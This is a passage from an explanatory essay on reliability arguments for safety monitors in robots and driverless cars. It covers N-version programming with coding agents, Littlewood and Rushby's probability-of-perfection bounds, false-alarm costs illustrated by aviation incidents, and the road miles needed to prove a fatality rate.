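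Majority voting among three versions greatly reduced failures in the experiment, but by far less than multiplying the failure rates would predict. The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, while the average majority vote of three failed on 0.004%. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 0.0001% of inputs, based on a calculation from the published failure counts.

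AI has made extra versions easy to produce, so the question now matters more in practice. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs. Two or more of the 48 failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake, made by models from different companies and in all three languages, was to use the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

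Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but the worst trios still failed 419 times. A vote can't correct an error that two of the three programs share. A manufacturer that has two AI agents write two monitors can therefore expect some benefit, but it can't claim that the pair's failure rate is the product of the two monitors' individual rates.

### A channel that may be perfect

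Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication is valid. Their work grew out of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two shutdown systems, either of which can stop the reactor. The primary system ran about 100,000 lines of software, too many to claim credibly that it had no faults, so it was required to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, and might plausibly have no design faults.

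They call a channel "perfect" if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates. Let *p* be the probability that channel A fails on a random demand, and *q* the probability that channel B is imperfect. The argument has four steps:

1. If A works on this demand, or B is perfect, the pair works. So the pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails whenever A does. The pair's probability of failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
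3. That probability equals the probability that B is imperfect, which is *q*, times the probability that A fails given that B is imperfect.
4. B's imperfection is a permanent fact about its design and doesn't vary between demands. For someone who already knows *p*, learning that B has a flaw somewhere doesn't change the chance that A fails on this demand. The second factor is therefore just *p*.

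So the pair fails on a random demand with probability at most *p* × *q*. If *p* is 1/1,000 and *q* is 1/100, the bound is 1/100,000. The result doesn't require the two channels to fail independently, because step 2 assumes the worst possible dependence.

A particular channel either has a flaw or doesn't, so *q* needs some explanation. Littlewood and Rushby suggest imagining all the programs that the same development process might have produced for the task. *q* is the fraction of those programs that have a flaw.

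For a machine with a monitor, the planner's rate of dangerous errors replaces *p*, and the accident rate is at most *d* × *q*. This bound has an advantage over one based on *pfd*, because *q* doesn't depend on the mix of demands. A manufacturer that retrains the planner has to measure *d* again but can keep *q*, as long as the monitor's specification still covers everything the planner can do.

The product can be a misleading forecast for a single fleet, though. The 1,000 robots produce 10,000 demands a year, so if *q* is 1/100, the bound is an average of 100 collisions a year. But all the robots use the same monitor design. There is a 99% chance that the design is perfect and the fleet never has such a collision, and a 1% chance that it is flawed and the fleet could have up to 10,000 a year. In practice the manufacturer would withdraw the robots after the first few collisions. A regulator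 should probably ask for both factors as well as their product.

Testing can improve on the worst-case assumption about a flawed monitor. If tests show that the monitor would miss at most one demand in 1,000 even if it is flawed, the average falls from 100 collisions a year to at most 0.1. But the one-in-1,000 figure is a failure rate, so it depends on the mix of demands and may change when the planner changes.

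### When the doubts are linked

The derivation treats *p* and *q* as known, but a real assessor is uncertain about both. If channel A fails in testing, for example, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would be a reason to doubt channel B too.

Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the developers understood the hazard, in which case *p* is 1/2,000 and *q* is 1/200. If they didn't, *p* is 1/20 and *q* is 1/2. The average values are then about 1/1,000 and 1/100, whose product is 1/100,000. But the average of the product is

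0.99 × (1/2,000 × 1/200) + 0.01 × (1/20 × 1/2) ≈ 1/4,000,

which is 25 times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance of a misunderstanding, because both channels are bad in that case.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by putting all the shared doubt into one number, *C*, the probability that some common problem undermines both channels. They assume that A then always fails and B is certainly imperfect. The bound becomes

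*C* + (1 − *C*) × *p* × *q*,

where *p* and *q* are now the assessor's average estimates if there is no common problem. They suggest 1/100,000 for *C*, which is also the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common causes. With *p* at 1/1,000 and *q* at 1/100, the total is about 2/100,000.

*C* then limits what the safety case can claim. Improving *p* and *q* to 1/10,000 each would reduce their product to one in 100 million, but the total would still be just over 1/100,000 because *C* alone is 1/100,000. That is already a strong claim. The assessor in the example, who had a 1% doubt, would have to set *C* at 1/100, which would make the bound useless. Littlewood and Rushby consider small values of *C* plausible because the shared requirements are the critical safety requirements, which get close scrutiny throughout the safety case. This is easier to accept for a reactor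 that must shut down when it gets too hot than for a robot moving among pedestrians, where a hazard is more likely to go unnoticed.

They also describe an alternative, which they summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Someone who is 95% sure that *p* is below 1/10,000 and 90% sure that *q* is below 1/10,000 can be at least 85% sure that the pair fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. This holds however the doubts are linked, but it doesn't limit how high the failure rate could be within the remaining 15% of doubt. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues also treat linked beliefs as the problem that remains after the multiplication is justified.

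### The cost of needless interventions

A monitor can also act when nothing is wrong. Suppose the delivery robot's monitor brakes needlessly once in 100 hours, and one in 20,000 of these stops injures somebody, perhaps a cyclist following close behind. That is one injury in 2 million hours, the same as the original rate of collisions from missed demands, so in this example needless braking doubles the number of people hurt.

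Littlewood and Rushby add the two kinds of failure together:

risk per hour ≤ *c*₁(*M*₁ + *d* × *q*₁) + *c*₂(*M*₂ + *g* × *q*₂).

The first part covers missed hazards and the second covers needless interventions. *c*₁ and *c*₂ are their respective costs, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the probabilities that the monitor is imperfect in each respect. *g* is how often it would intervene needlessly if it were imperfect. *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the rates of failures caused by mechanisms the monitor shares with the rest of the machine, such as sensors.

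A good planner keeps *d* small but doesn't affect the second part, because the monitor causes needless interventions by itself. Littlewood and Rushby therefore think a modest *q*₁ of 1/1,000 is very useful, whereas *q*₂ may have to be as low as 1/1,000,000. The requirement on *q*₂ is less strict if a false alarm does little harm or if tests show that *g* is small.

Even a perfect monitor can intervene at the wrong time if its rule is a poor guide to the hazard. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data, so it triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the main instrument displays. The aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor had followed its rule, so a *q*₂ of zero wouldn't have helped. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the rule's accuracy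 varies from one situation to another, so engineers have to estimate it as a failure rate, separately from *q*.

Suppressing alarms can also be dangerous. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. An independent device could detect low fuel, but the warning computer discarded its signal unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby guess that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. This rule made the independent warning depend on correctly detecting failures in the computers it was meant to check.

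### What road miles can show

A manufacturer could avoid estimating *q* by measuring the accident rate of the whole machine directly. For rare accidents, this takes an enormous amount of driving. The figure of 275 million miles that Jackson and colleagues cite comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND.

Their benchmark is the US death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Let *F* be that rate per mile. A car with exactly this rate drives *n* miles without a death with probability (1 − *F*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the real rate is lower, this probability has to be no more than 5%:

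(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to show that its death rate is below the benchmark. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

In 2016 no driverless fleet was anywhere near 275 million miles, but Waymo reports having driven over 270 million fully autonomous miles by the end of June 2026. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo drove 50 million of those in the last three months, so it has very probably passed 275 million since.

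However, the calculation assumes that no one died over the miles driven. An Arizona news report, *Data*, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and died after being hit by another car. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the human benchmark also counts deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles. Clubic notes that Waymo has still driven too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

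The miles do support claims about more common injuries. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than its estimate for human drivers over the same distance. Clubic also describes an independent study by an American insurers' institute that found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over 50 million Waymo miles.

These are impressive results for a service already running, but they don't give a failure rate for next month's software. The calculation assumes that every mile has the same risk. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message on a system-safety mailing list, agrees that such assumptions are normally wrong but calls the calculation useful for exposing overoptimistic claims. Its writer prefers to ask how much the miles add to the confidence engineers already had from designing the car carefully.

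The problem is much worse in aviation, where failures that could destroy an airliner must occur less than about once in a billion hours. Showing this by the same method would take 3 billion failure-free hours of testing, or some 340,000 years for one aircraft. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that using several versions of the software doesn't avoid the problem, because at such low rates experiments can't establish that the versions fail independently.

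A safety case with a trusted base needs less testing because it splits the failure rate into how often the monitor is needed and how often it then fails. About 30,000 random demands without a failure give 95% confidence that a monitor's *pfd* is below 1/10,000, which Littlewood and Rushby consider about as low as testing can credibly go. If the demands have to arise naturally, at one per robot every 200 hours of operation, the fleet of 1,000 robots would need three years to produce them. Staging the demands is faster, but someone then has to show that they match the mix that arises in real use.

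### What could justify *q*

Nobody can directly observe that a monitor is perfect, so *q* is partly a judgement. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 1/100 to 1/10,000 credible for a simple channel with thorough verification. They admitted in 2012 that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities. They add that if the final checks find even one fault, the claim of perfection is lost and the developers must replace the whole channel.

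*Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* uses one source of evidence, the performance of earlier products of the same kind. To be 95% sure by counting alone that *q* is below 1/100, a manufacturer would need about 300 earlier monitors from the same process, all of them known to be perfect. Few manufacturers will have that many, and years of service without a failure don't prove that a monitor is perfect.

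A proof is stronger evidence, but it doesn't rule out a mistake in the specification. Jackson and colleagues proved that a LiDAR monitor meets its specification, but the monitor accepts a certificate with no laser readings, so it is imperfect. This is only one research prototype, but it is a reason not to infer a tiny *q* from short code and a valid proof.

The sensors, processor and brakes need a number of their own. Hardware wears out and sensors have bad days, so perfection is the wrong standard for them. If *s* is the probability that some part the monitor needs fails on a demand, the accident rate is at most

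*d* × (*q* + *s*).

With *q* at 1/10,000 and *s* at 1/100, further work on the proof is almost pointless, and the manufacturer should buy a better sensor.

The problem of hard demands also applies to *s*. Suppose the robot's range sensor misses one obstacle in 100 in heavy rain and none in dry weather, and it rains heavily 1% of the time. Over all obstacles, the sensor misses one in 10,000. But the planner's camera also works badly in heavy rain, so half of the planner's dangerous mistakes happen then. When the planner makes a dangerous mistake, the sensor misses one obstacle in 200, which is 50 times its overall rate. The manufacturer therefore has to measure *s* in the conditions in which the planner makes mistakes, and measure it again if a new planner makes them in different conditions.

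A learned monitor is even harder to fit into this argument. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that nobody can yet explain in detail how a neural network works. It is therefore hard to justify any *q* much below 1 for a network that recognises pedestrians. Engineers can estimate its failure rate instead. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) estimates the probability that a classifier gets a random input wrong. Its method combines evidence about how the classifier handles small changes to its inputs with data on how often each kind of input occurs in use. The paper tries the method on simulated underwater vehicles and real ground vehicles.

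This number is useful, but it is a failure rate like *p*, so multiplying it by the planner's error rate is the same unsafe shortcut. The theorem that Wan and colleagues proved in 2026 avoids the shortcut by assuming nothing about the planner, but the safety case then can't include any credit for a planner that rarely makes mistakes. At ten decisions a second, a claim of less than one harmful event in a million hours would require the gate's average error probability to be below about one in 36 billion per decision, which is far lower than testing can show. A manufacturer with a learned monitor can still test it on the planner's actual mistakes, which accounts for any weaknesses the two share. But the manufacturer can then credibly claim a *pfd* of about 1/10,000 at best, and has to repeat the tests when it retrains either network.
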